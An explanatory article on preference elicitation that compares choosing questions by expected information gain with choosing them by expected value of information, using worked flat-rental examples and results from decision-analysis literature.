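# Choosing preference questions by information gain or by value to the decision

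## How to score a question by information and by value

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking them questions, usually so that a computer system can recommend something or choose on their behalf. An online shop might use it to suggest a camera, and a clinic might use it to help a patient pick a treatment. Questions take time and effort to answer, so the system should ask few of them and choose them well. To do that, it needs to score each question it could ask.

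Two scores are common. Expected information gain (EIG) measures how much the answer to a question should reduce the system's uncertainty about the person's preferences. Expected value of information (EVOI) measures how much the answer should improve the choice the system then makes. The same question often scores highest on both, since knowing more about a person often helps the system choose better. But some facts about a person don't affect the choice at hand, so the question with the highest EIG can have an EVOI of zero.

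### The elicitation setting

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes a system with a fixed set of options that it can finally choose or recommend. The outcome of each option is known, at least as a set of probabilities, but how much the user would like it is unknown.

A utility function puts a number on that liking. Its unknown numbers are called the utility parameters, written together as θ. In the recommender model from *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020), every item is a list of attributes, the user has a weight for each attribute, and the utility of an item is the weighted sum. Here θ is the list of weights, which for a flat might include those on quiet, minutes of commuting and rent.

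The system also has a belief about θ, which is a probability distribution over the values θ could take. This belief is called the prior before an answer and the posterior after it. An option's expected utility is its utility averaged over the belief. The option with the highest expected utility is the Bayes-optimal choice, which the system would pick if it had to stop asking now. When utility is a weighted sum, an option's expected utility depends only on the mean of each weight, so the spread of the belief around those means doesn't affect which option has the highest expected utility.

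A question q has a set of possible answers y and an answer model, p(y | q, θ), which gives the probability of each answer from a user whose parameters are θ. Boutilier concentrates on a classic type of question, the standard gamble, in which the user chooses between getting a given outcome for sure and taking a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. An honest answer shows whether the user's utility for the given outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above or below l. Boutilier's answer model allows for mistakes at a fixed rate.

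Vendrov and colleagues instead have the user pick a favourite from a short list of items. In their noiseless model, the user always picks the item with the highest utility. In their logistic model, the probability of picking an item is proportional to e^(u/τ), where u is the item's utility and τ sets the amount of noise, so mistakes become more likely as the items get closer in value. If two items are 1 point apart and τ is about 0.46, the user picks the better one 90% of the time.

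Once the answer arrives, the system updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | y, q) = p(y | q, θ) · p(θ) / p(y | q)

The denominator is the overall probability of the answer, which the system computes by averaging the answer model over the prior. After the last answer, the system makes the Bayes-optimal choice under its final belief.

### The two formulas

Shannon entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty in a probability distribution. If θ has a finite number of possible values, its entropy in bits is

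H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) · log₂ p(θ)

with the sum running over those values. Entropy is zero when the system is certain of θ, and it is 1 bit when θ has two equally likely values. (For continuous weights an integral replaces the sum.) The EIG of a question is the entropy now, minus the entropy the system expects to have after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) · H(θ | y, q)

Here the sum runs over the answers. Information theorists know this quantity as the mutual information between θ and the answer. Mutual information is symmetric, so the system can also compute it from the side of the answers:

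EIG(q) = H(y | q) − Σ p(θ) · H(y | q, θ)

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew θ, which is the noise. A question therefore has a high EIG when the system cannot predict the answer but the user can give it reliably.

To define EVOI, write EU(x) for the expected utility of option x under the current belief and EU(x | y, q) for its expected utility after answer y. Then

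EVOI(q) = Σ p(y | q) · max EU(x | y, q) − max EU(x)

where each maximum runs over the options. The last term is what the system would get by choosing now. The sum is what it expects to get if it can wait for the answer and choose again.

Most of the work is the same for both scores:

1. List the possible answers to the question.
2. Find the probability of each answer by averaging the answer model over the current belief.
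3. Use Bayes' rule to find the posterior that would follow each answer.
4. For EIG, measure the entropy of each posterior. For EVOI, find the best option under each posterior and note its expected utility.
5. Average the results, using the probabilities from step 2, and take the difference from the figure before the question.

Neither score can be negative. For EVOI, this is because the system can always ignore the answer and keep its old choice, so waiting for the answer cannot lower the expected result. EIG is never negative on average, but a single answer can leave the system less certain.

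### Renting a flat

Suppose an assistant must rent flat A or flat B for a user. Flat B is worth 1 point more than A if the user values quiet above a short commute, and 1 point less otherwise. The assistant puts the probability of "quiet" at 0.2. Here θ has only two values, "quiet" and "commute", and since only the difference between the flats matters, A can have a utility of 0. Before any question:

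- EU(A) = 0
- EU(B) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6
- H(θ) = −0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 = 0.464 + 0.258 = 0.722 bits

So A is the Bayes-optimal choice. The obvious question to ask is whether the user cares more about quiet or the commute. If the user always answers truthfully, the answer removes all the uncertainty, and the EIG is the full 0.722 bits. With probability 0.2, the assistant learns that it should switch to B and gains 1 point. With probability 0.8, it rents A, as it would have done anyway. The EVOI is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 − 0 = 0.2 points.

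Now suppose the answer is right only 90% of the time, whichever the user really prefers. The probabilities of the two answers are:

- p("quiet") = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26
- p("commute") = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user really values quiet more:

- after "quiet": 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.692
- after "commute": 0.02 / 0.74 = 0.027

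For EIG, the assistant measures the entropy of each posterior and averages:

- after "quiet": −0.692 × log₂ 0.692 − 0.308 × log₂ 0.308 = 0.367 + 0.523 = 0.890 bits
- after "commute": −0.027 × log₂ 0.027 − 0.973 × log₂ 0.973 = 0.141 + 0.038 = 0.179 bits
- expected entropy: 0.26 × 0.890 + 0.74 × 0.179 = 0.232 + 0.133 = 0.364 bits, after rounding
- EIG = 0.722 − 0.364 = 0.358 bits

The formula that uses the entropy of the answers gives the same figure with less work. A 26/74 answer has an entropy of 0.827 bits and a 90/10 error has 0.469 bits, so the difference is 0.358 bits.

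For EVOI, the assistant chooses again after each answer:

- after "quiet": EU(B) = 0.692 − 0.308 = 0.385 (from the unrounded figures), which beats 0, so it rents B
- after "commute": EU(B) = 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946, which is below 0, so it rents A and gets 0
- expected utility with the answer: 0.26 × 0.385 + 0.74 × 0 = 0.10
- EVOI = 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 points

| | Truthful answer | Answer right 90% of the time |
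|---|---|---|
| EIG | 0.722 bits | 0.358 bits |
| EVOI | 0.2 points | 0.10 points |

Noise of 10% roughly halves the question's score under either rule, but the two answers contribute differently under each. When the user says "commute", entropy falls from 0.722 to 0.179 bits and the assistant rents the flat it already planned to rent. When the user says "quiet", entropy rises to 0.890 bits, because the answer moves a fairly confident belief closer to even odds. Weighted by probability, "commute" contributes +0.402 bits to the EIG and "quiet" contributes −0.044. Yet all of the EVOI comes from "quiet", the only answer that changes what the assistant does.

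The two scores also have different units, which matters when answering a question takes effort. Boutilier assigns each question a penalty for that effort and counts the question as worth asking if its EVOI exceeds the penalty. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.15 points, the assistant should ask the question when it expects a truthful answer (0.2 points) and skip it when it expects 90% accuracy (0.10 points). EIG can't be compared with the penalty in this way unless someone specifies how many points a bit is worth. A system that ranks questions by EIG therefore needs another rule for when to stop.

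### Where the two rules come from

EIG grew out of the design of scientific experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's measure of information in communication to compare experiments, starting from a prior over the parameter of interest. Lindley intended it for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Statisticians call the quantity Lindley's measure, and *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes it as widely used, including for the design of experiments. An assistant with a flat to rent has a decision to reach, so it is outside the case Lindley had in mind. EIG may still suit the task, but using it there needs a separate argument.

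Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint the 1966 paper in which Ronald Howard assigned a monetary value to information. Howard objected that Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. By that measure, if losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard instead imagined a clairvoyant who reveals an unknown quantity before the decision, and compared the expected profit with and without this help.

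His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing the cost in advance would add 1/96 to that, and knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. By Shannon's measure, the rival bid takes just one more bit than the cost to narrow down to the same precision, because its range is twice as wide. But knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much money, because the company can then decide whether it wins the contract. If it knows only its own cost, it still has to guess the rival bid.

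Howard also pointed out that no real investigation of an unknown can be worth more than clairvoyance about it. In the flats example, the value of clairvoyance is 0.2 points, so no question about quiet and commuting can be worth more than that.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) extended Howard's method from business decisions to a user's preferences in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. They treated a person's utilities as random variables, with a prior drawn from records of similar people, so the method could apply to preferences as well as to costs and rival bids. Their system finds the best strategy under its current belief, asks the standard-gamble question with the highest EVOI, updates the belief on the answer and repeats. It stops when its expected loss falls below a threshold. The loss is the difference between the user's utility under the strategy that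 is truly best for them and under the recommended one. In the flats example, the expected loss before any question is 0.2 points, because A is the wrong flat with probability 0.2 and the mistake would lose the user 1 point.

Chajewska and colleagues tried the procedure on decisions about prenatal testing, where the possible tests carry a risk of miscarriage and the best choice depends a good deal on how the woman feels about each outcome. They used 51 utility functions that earlier researchers had collected from pregnant women, repeatedly estimating the prior from four fifths of them and testing on the rest. Although the model had 108 outcomes, the system needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, to reach the looser of two stopping thresholds, with an average loss of 0.01 to 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The tighter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions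 and left a loss of 0.001 to 0.015. This is good evidence, though from a small sample, that a system can decide well while knowing very little about most of a person's preferences. The experiment did not test EIG, so it doesn't show that EVOI is better.

In 2004, Abbas applied entropy to the same kind of elicitation, with an algorithm that uses information theory to choose yes/no questions about utilities.

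### What each score costs to compute

Both scores require the answer probabilities. EIG can be computed from just the belief and the answer model. EVOI also requires the best option under every possible answer, so the system has to solve its decision problem again for each answer to each question it is considering. This takes little computation with two flats, but much more with a large catalogue.

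A system often represents its belief as a sample of m possible values of θ. Vendrov and colleagues report that computing the EVOI of one question takes O(Nmk²) time, where N is the number of items in the catalogue and k is the number of items the user must compare. For 10,000 items, 1,000 samples and a choice between two items, that is on the order of 40 million steps per question, and there are about 50 million pairs to ask about. A system with weighted-sum utilities can instead average the sampled weights once for each answer and score every item with that average, which takes roughly 24,000 steps per question. EIG, computed from the probabilities of the answers, takes about 2,000 because it involves only the two items in the question.

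Using EIG leaves the other half of the problem unsolved, because a system that wants the best of the 50 million pairs must search among them under either rule. So Vendrov and colleagues seem about right to call information-gain criteria "often more tractable". They add that often only a small part of the information is relevant to the decision, which is why they worked on reducing the computation EVOI needs.

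The gap between the rules is widest when choosing a decision is itself a hard computation. In the prenatal problem, the system must pick a test and then decide what to do about the result, so each re-optimisation means solving a decision tree. Chajewska and colleagues kept this manageable by proving that, for a question of the form "is the utility of this outcome above s?", the value of s with the highest EVOI is always a point at which two strategies tie. The system therefore needs to check only a short list of values. The proof treats the utilities of different outcomes as independent, and for correlated utilities they used an approximation. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, instead assumed that utility is a sum of terms, each involving only a few attributes. This let them compute EVOI fast enough for live use in a product-configuration problem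 with 26 variables.

To find good questions in a catalogue, Vendrov and colleagues use a shortcut from earlier work by Viappiani and Boutilier. It starts with any pair of items as the question, finds the item the system would recommend after each possible answer, and makes those two items the new question. It repeats this until the pair stops changing. If the user answers without noise, no step can lower the EVOI, and with logistic noise any loss at each step has a known limit. The procedure converges quickly and finds good questions when the set of items is small, though it does not guarantee the best one. For larger sets, Vendrov and colleagues let the items' attributes vary continuously, improve an imaginary pair by gradient ascent, and then replace it with the nearest real items. In their experiments, this matched the best existing methods and handled much larger catalogues.

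All of these figures are for myopic scoring, which treats each question as if it were the last. Looking further ahead takes far more computation. Chajewska and colleagues call it intractable to compute a question's full value, which accounts for every later question and answer. Boutilier instead modeled the whole conversation as a POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for making a sequence of decisions when the true state is hidden) and approximated its solution in advance, so that the system could respond quickly during the conversation.

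Scoring one question at a time is riskier for EVOI than for EIG. Howard's bidding company would gain 29/96 from learning its cost and the rival bid together, but the separate gains add up to only 28/96. Boutilier notes that if no single answer could change the choice, myopic EVOI is zero for every question and the system stops asking, even when two answers together would have changed it. For EIG, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, studied a system that repeatedly asks the user to pick a favourite from a small set. They proved that, under certain assumptions about noise, choosing the question with the largest expected fall in entropy at each step is also the best way to reduce entropy over the whole series.

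## Questions that inform without improving the choice

In the flats example so far, the assistant has had only one thing to learn about the user, and it settles which flat is better. A realistic belief covers many preferences, most of which make no difference to the choice between A and B. The question about quiet and commuting has an EIG of 0.722 bits and an EVOI of 0.2 points when the user answers truthfully. A question about a preference that doesn't affect the choice can have a far higher EIG and still have an EVOI of zero. This can happen for three reasons.

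### An attribute that both flats share

Suppose flats A and B have identical kitchens, and the assistant doesn't know how much such a kitchen is worth to the user. It could be worth any whole number of points from 0 to 7, with all eight values equally likely and independent of how the user feels about quiet. A truthful answer to "how much is this kitchen worth to you?" narrows the eight values to one, so the question's EIG is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, about four times that of the question about quiet.

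For EVOI, write k for the worth of the kitchen. Flat A is then worth k, and flat B is worth k + 1 or k − 1:

- before the question: EU(A) = 3.5 and EU(B) = 3.5 − 0.6 = 2.9
- after the answer k: EU(A) = k and EU(B) = k − 0.6
- EVOI = (average of k over the eight levels) − 3.5 = 3.5 − 3.5 = 0

Flat A leads by 0.6 points whatever the user says. The answer improves the assistant's estimate of how much the user will enjoy A, but it doesn't change which flat the assistant rents.

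Boutilier points out that if some attribute values can't occur in a given situation, their utilities don't affect the decision. Here, no flat without this kitchen is on offer. Boutilier adds that even relevant information may improve the decision only marginally. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, gives the example of a system that recommends homes in Boston and is highly uncertain how its user feels about high altitudes. Altitude isn't relevant to choosing among Boston homes, so the system should ask about other things, even if it is less uncertain about them.

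Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, show how to spot some worthless questions without arithmetic. They draw the decision as a graph that links the unknowns, the choice and the resulting utility. If an unknown is probabilistically independent of the utility once the choice is fixed, learning it has zero value. This theorem doesn't directly cover the kitchen, because the kitchen has a large effect on the user's utility. But if the assistant subtracts the worth of flat A from both flats, every comparison between them stays the same and k cancels. A is then worth 0 and B is worth 1 or −1, as in the original example, and the theorem applies.

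It applies only because the kitchen is unrelated to quiet. Suppose instead that, in records of past tenants, 80% of those who rate the kitchen at 6 or 7 points put quiet first, and none of the others do. The overall probability of "quiet" is still 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. An answer of 6 or 7 now makes B the better choice, with an expected lead of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, so the kitchen question has an EVOI of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 points. Its EIG is still 3 bits. Another theorem from Poh and Horvitz limits this indirect value. The kitchen affects the comparison between the flats only through what it reveals about quiet, so learning about the kitchen can't be worth more than learning about quiet directly.

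Cohn describes a human realtor who uses the same kind of connection. The realtor can't decide between two neighbourhoods and asks whether the customer has children. The answer helps the realtor predict how much the customer will care about good schools, even though it doesn't describe any home.

### An option that could never win

Now suppose a third flat, C, is also on the market. It is worth 2, 3, 4 or 5 points less to the user than A, with equal probability. Asking the user to rate C gives 2 bits of information but has no value to the decision, because B is never more than 1 point worse than A, so C comes last whatever the rating. C is a dominated option, meaning that another option beats it under every utility function the assistant still thinks possible.

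The same thing can happen on a larger scale in automated negotiation, where software bargains on a user's behalf. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, argue that entropy measures over the user's utilities suit this task badly because only certain deals are likely to end in agreement, such as those that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off. The value of knowing the user's preferences can therefore "vary wildly" from one deal to another. A system that asks the user to rate deals the other side would never accept may learn a lot about the user without bargaining any better.

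Choosing questions by information gain doesn't stop a system from asking about poor options. For a robot that asks users to compare possible movements, *Improving through Interaction* (2026) finds that a comparison scores highest when the two movements are equally good under the robot's current estimate and as different as possible in their features. Both movements can be poor. Likewise, two flats tied at the bottom of the user's list would fit this description as well as two tied at the top.

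### More precision than the choice needs

So far, A has been exactly 1 point better than B for a user who puts the commute first. Suppose instead that 1 point is the average, and that A's lead for such a user is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 or 1.75 points. The user has just said, truthfully, that the commute comes first. The assistant could then ask how much more it matters. The answer would give 2 bits of information, but A is better at all four levels, so the question has no value to the decision.

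An example from Baarslag and Kaisers shows when extra precision becomes useful. A household's software can offer a neighbour two energy deals, x and y, and must decide which to offer first. The household's utility for x is known to be below 0.75. Its utility for y is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The software can ask the household, "Is y worth more than 0.75?" Both answers are equally likely, so the question's EIG is 1 bit.

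Whatever the chances of acceptance, the software does best to offer the deal with the higher expected utility first. Before the question, that is y, at 0.75. A "yes" raises y to 0.875 and changes nothing. A "no" lowers it to 0.625, and what happens next depends on x:

- If x is worth 0.6, y still comes first, and the EVOI is 0.
- If x is worth 0.7, the software switches to x. Assuming the neighbour accepts whichever deal comes first, it gains 0.7 − 0.625 = 0.075 with probability 0.5, so the EVOI is 0.0375.

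The EIG is 1 bit in both cases, because the utility of x doesn't appear in the calculation.

### Splitting the information gain

The kitchen, flat C and the follow-up about the commute have something in common that can be stated mathematically. Let a* be the best option for the user, the one the system would choose if it knew θ. Given a rule for breaking ties, θ determines a*.

Take the formula for EIG that uses the entropy of the answers, leave out q, and write H(y | θ) for its noise term:

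I(θ; y) = H(y) − H(y | θ)

Adding and subtracting H(y | a*), the entropy that would remain for someone who knew only the best option, gives

I(θ; y) = [H(y) − H(y | a*)] + [H(y | a*) − H(y | θ)]

The left-hand bracket is I(a*; y), the information that the answer carries about which option is best. To interpret the other bracket, note that anyone who knows θ also knows a*, so H(y | θ) is the same as H(y | θ, a*). The bracket is therefore I(θ; y | a*), the information that the answer would add about θ for someone who already knew the best option. So

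I(θ; y) = I(a*; y) + I(θ; y | a*)

Neither part can be negative, so information about the best option can never exceed information about θ. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) uses this inequality in studying algorithms that learn by trying actions. It warns that an algorithm that seeks information about θ could spend effort on facts irrelevant to its decision.

In the original version of the kitchen question, the assistant would learn nothing about the kitchen's worth from knowing which flat is best, and vice versa. The split is therefore 0 + 3 bits. The table gives the split for each question about flats, assuming truthful answers.

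| Question | Bits about the best flat | Other bits about θ | EIG | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet or commute? | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen, unrelated to quiet | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Kitchen, when it helps to predict quiet | 0.541 | 2.459 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Flat C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| How much more the commute matters, after "commute" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The "other bits" distinguish between users who should get the same flat. (In work on learning reward functions, they distinguish between reward functions that induce the same behaviour.) EIG gives these bits full weight, which biases it toward questions that identify the person over questions that help choose a flat for them.

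The bias can be large because the choice limits only one of the two parts. The information about the best option can't exceed the assistant's uncertainty about which option is best, which is at most 1 bit for two flats and is 0.722 bits here. The other part can keep growing as the assistant considers more attributes and more levels of each. Suppose the assistant has 5.722 bits of uncertainty in total, covering quiet, the unrelated kitchen and flat C, and has time for two questions. If it ranks questions by EIG, it asks about the kitchen and then about flat C. The answers remove 87% of its uncertainty about the user, but it still rents A, as it would have without asking anything, and its expected loss is still 0.2 points.

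A designer can make this worse without changing the flats. Suppose θ also includes the user's favourite among 16 football clubs, all equally likely and unrelated to everything else. The favourite club doesn't affect the utility of any flat, so each existing question keeps its EVOI, and a question about the club has an EVOI of zero. But adding that question raises the highest available EIG from 3 bits to 4. Scoring the kitchen in half points, with 16 levels instead of 8, would also raise it to 4. The EIG ranking therefore depends partly on how many things the designer chose to describe and how finely, while the EVOI of the question about quiet stays at 0.2 points.

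Unreliable answers limit the effect somewhat. If the user named the right kitchen level only half the time, and otherwise picked one of the other seven at random, the EIG of the kitchen question would fall to about 0.60 bits, below that of the question about quiet. But the ranking would change only because people are bad at rating kitchens on an eight-level scale. An irrelevant question that they could answer easily would still rank first.

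*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses information gain to choose questions. A robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which they prefer, choosing the pair that maximises the mutual information between the answer and the weights of the person's reward function. The method directs these questions toward selected features of the movements. This makes irrelevant questions less likely if the selected features are the right ones, but the score still doesn't include the value of any decision.

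### Why information about the best option is not value either

Ranking questions on I(a*; y) alone would deal with the kitchen and flat C, but the number of bits an answer gives about the best option still doesn't measure how much worse the other options are.

Suppose the assistant must also order a name plate for the door, in black or white. The user is equally likely to prefer either, and getting the right colour is worth 0.02 points. Each option is now a flat and a colour. Asking about the colour gives 1 bit, all of it about the best option, and is worth 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 points. Asking about quiet gives 0.722 bits about the best option and is worth 0.2 points. Ranking questions by information about the best option therefore puts the colour question first, although it is worth a twentieth as much as the question about quiet.

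*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), which studies how a program should spend its computing time, uses the same construction to prove a general result. For any fraction, however small, there is a problem in which the computation this ranking puts first is worth less than that fraction of the best one available, even though both take the same computing time. The proof shrinks the smaller stake. If the right colour were worth 0.002 points, the question about it would be worth 0.001 points but would still give 1 bit.

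Information about the best option can also leave the choice unchanged. In an example from Cohn, a system has four options and faces three equally likely types of user. Option 1 is worth 1 point to type 1, option 2 is worth 2 points to type 2, and option 3 is worth 3 points to type 3, but each of these loses 300 points if it goes to the wrong type. Option 4 is always worth 0, so the system initially prefers it.

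The system asks whether the user prefers option 2 or option 3. A type 1 user dislikes both equally and picks at random. If the answer is "option 2", the user is type 2 with probability 2/3 and type 1 with probability 1/3. The question provides 0.67 bits of information about which option is best, since each type has a different best option. But the expected utility of option 2 is now 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 300, or about −99 points. The answer "option 3" leads to much the same result, so the system stays with option 4 either way and the EVOI is zero.

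### Useful questions about flats nobody will rent

A system should sometimes ask about dominated options. The question about flat C was worthless because the answer revealed nothing about how A compares with B, but questions about other dominated flats can reveal a good deal about that comparison.

Suppose flats D and E are both so far over the user's budget that A beats them whatever the user's tastes. They differ only in that D is quiet with a long commute, while E is noisy with a short one. If the assistant asks which of the two the user would prefer, the answer shows whether quiet or the commute matters more to the user. The question gives 0.722 bits and is worth 0.2 points, the same as asking about quiet directly.

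Cohn distinguishes between askable decisions, which a system can ask about, and doable decisions, which it can take. The two sets may differ for good reasons. Someone moving from Chicago to Boston may find it hard to compare homes in Boston, where the transport lines and crime rates are unfamiliar, but could easily compare homes in Chicago. The system could then use those answers to choose a home in Boston.

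Cohn works through a case with six homes, of which the system can ask about only four. Two of the four are too expensive, and one of those is in a gated community. The other two are affordable and differ only in their distance from the subway. The two homes the system can't ask about are the best candidates to recommend. Both are affordable and near the subway, but only one is in a gated community. The system has information that the user feels strongly about gated communities and cares much less about distance from the subway, but not whether the user wants to live in a gated community. The best question is therefore which of the two unaffordable homes the user prefers.

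A system could easily miss this if it scored each question by how well the answer would help it choose among the homes it can ask about. It would then ask about the two affordable homes and learn about the subway, which might have no value for the recommendation it has to make. Cohn tested this shortcut on a dataset of 506 housing options in the Boston area. When he drew the askable and doable homes independently, the shortcut picked better questions than chance but did much worse than picking the question with the highest EVOI. When he drew the askable homes from among the doable ones, the shortcut did far better. He also proved that the EVOI lost is at most twice the largest possible gap in worth between a doable home and its closest askable match.

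*Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) gives a more extreme example, adapted from Russo and Van Roy, in which the system learns by acting instead of asking. One of K ordinary actions has a loss of 0 and the rest have a loss of 1, but the system doesn't know which one has zero loss. Another action has a higher expected loss than any of these, but its exact loss identifies the zero-loss action. The best plan is to take this worst action once and the zero-loss action from then on.

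If the system can ask about the options it might actually choose, it gains nothing by asking about anything else instead. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, prove this for a single question with a fixed number k of possible answers. The best question of the form "which of these k options do you prefer?" has an EVOI at least as high as that of any other question with k answers. This is because any other question leads the system to choose some option after each answer, and the system could show the user those options instead. A user who knows their own preferences will pick the best of them, which is at least as good as the one the system would have picked. With two flats, for example, no yes/no question has a higher EVOI than "A or B?". The proof assumes that the user can compare the options accurately, which the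 person moving to Boston may not be able to do.

### Checks before asking

A system can catch many worthless questions with two checks, even if it ranks the rest by EIG.

1. Do all the live options share the attribute? Live options are those that no other option dominates. When utility is a weighted sum, a weight affects the comparison between two options only through the difference in that attribute. If the difference is zero for every pair of live options, the weight can't affect the choice.
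2. Does any answer change the choice? The system finds the Bayes-optimal choice after each possible answer. If its current choice is still the best after every one, the EVOI is exactly zero. If at least one possible answer makes another option strictly better, the EVOI is positive.

It makes sense to check for a shared attribute first, because this needs only the list of live options and their attributes. The system should repeat the check as options drop out. Once only flats with balconies remain, it no longer needs to ask what a balcony is worth. A shared attribute suggests that a question about it is useless, but doesn't prove it. The answer may help predict other weights, as the answer about the kitchen did in the version with past tenants. Utility may also not be a simple sum. A good kitchen might be worth more to someone who gets home early enough to cook, so it would add more to the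 flat with the short commute.

Checking whether any answer would change the choice covers both exceptions, provided the system's model includes them. This check takes more computation, but the system can stop as soon as it finds such an answer.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the decision to stop asking. Its assistant stops once acting now is worth at least as much as asking another question, after subtracting a penalty for asking. One set of experiments put no limit on the number of questions and set the penalty at only 0.0005 per question, to keep the assistant from asking forever. Asking a question that can't change the choice is worth no more than acting now, so even that small penalty rules it out. Like any rule that checks one question at a time, this one can also reject questions that are useful only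 together.

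## Questions that say little but change the choice

A question can be worth asking even if it gives less than a hundredth of a bit of information. The kitchen question, by contrast, gives 3 bits but has no value when the kitchen is unrelated to quiet. Graphing the two scores shows why both cases occur.

### A line with a kink and a smooth arch

Let p be the probability that flat B is better for the user than flat A. In the running example p starts at 0.2, but suppose it could be anything from 0 to 1. Flat A is worth 0 and the expected utility of B is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1, so the value of the best choice is

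V(p) = max(0, 2p − 1)

Plotted against p, V stays at 0 while A is the Bayes-optimal choice, then rises in a straight line once B is. The kink is at p = 0.5, where the assistant switches from flat A to flat B. The entropy of the belief is a smooth arch over the same range, with no straight segments.

| Probability that B is better | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
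| Value of the best choice (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.722 | 0.971 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.722 | 0 |

Each answer moves p to a posterior, and the average of the posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, is the prior. Both scores can therefore be read off the graphs. For a question with two answers, draw a straight line on each graph between the points at the two posteriors. At the prior, the line's height above V is the EVOI, and its distance below the entropy curve is the EIG.

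The entropy curve bends everywhere, so any question whose answer would change the belief has a positive EIG. The graph of V is straight except at the kink, where the best choice changes, so a question has a positive EVOI only if its possible answers lead to posteriors on opposite sides of the kink. If both posteriors are on the same side, the same choice is best whatever the answer, and the EVOI is zero.

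With more options there can be more kinks. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, give an example with two possible states of the world and three actions worth considering. If p is the probability of the second state, the actions are worth 3(1 − p), 2 and 2.5p. The best action changes at p = 1/3 and again at p = 4/5. Suppose p is now 0.5, so the action that always pays 2 is best:

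- An answer that moves p to 0.35 or 0.65, with equal probability, gives 0.066 bits and is worth nothing.
- An answer that moves p to 0.30 or 0.70 crosses the kink at 1/3. At 0.30 the first action is worth 2.1, so the EVOI is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

De Lara and Gossner call the range from 1/3 to 4/5 the confidence set of the belief. They prove that information has value exactly when it has some chance of moving the belief outside this set.

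For any finite set of options, V is the highest of several straight lines, one per option (or flat surfaces, when θ has more than two values). De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, points out that such a function is convex, meaning that a line joining two points on it never dips below it. This is why EVOI can't be negative.

### A desk and a sofa

Suppose the assistant also has to buy a desk and a sofa, and there are two of each to choose from. In both cases, B is worth either 1 point more than A or 1 point less, and the two choices have nothing to do with each other. The assistant puts the probability that desk B is better at 0.49, and the probability that sofa B is better at 0.90. It can ask one question about each:

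- "Do you mostly work on a laptop?" About 55% of the people who would be better off with desk B say yes, and about 45% of the others do. The answer moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.54 or 0.44, equally likely.
- "Do you ever nap on the sofa?" Here 55% of the people who would be better off with sofa B say yes, and 5% of the others do. The answer moves the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 or 0.81, equally likely.

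For the desk:

- EIG = 0.9997 − (0.5 × 0.9954 + 0.5 × 0.9896) = 0.0072 bits
- before the question: EU(B) = −0.02, so the assistant would buy desk A and get 0
- after "yes": EU(B) = 0.08, so it buys desk B
- after "no": EU(B) = −0.12, so it buys desk A
- EVOI = 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0.04 points

For the sofa:

- EIG = 0.469 − (0.5 × 0.081 + 0.5 × 0.701) = 0.078 bits
- before the question: EU(B) = 0.80, so the assistant would buy sofa B
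- after "yes": EU(B) = 0.98
- after "no": EU(B) = 0.62
- EVOI = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.62 − 0.80 = 0 points

The sofa question gives almost eleven times as much information, but the assistant buys sofa B whatever the user says.

Even two questions about the same fact can rank differently under the two rules, if people get them wrong in different ways. In the quiet and commuting example, with the probability of "quiet" at 0.2, the assistant could ask, "Would you like a quiet street?" Everyone who puts quiet first says yes, but so do a quarter of those who put the commute first. A "yes" raises the probability only to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which is at the kink, so the question has no value to the decision, although its EIG is 0.322 bits.

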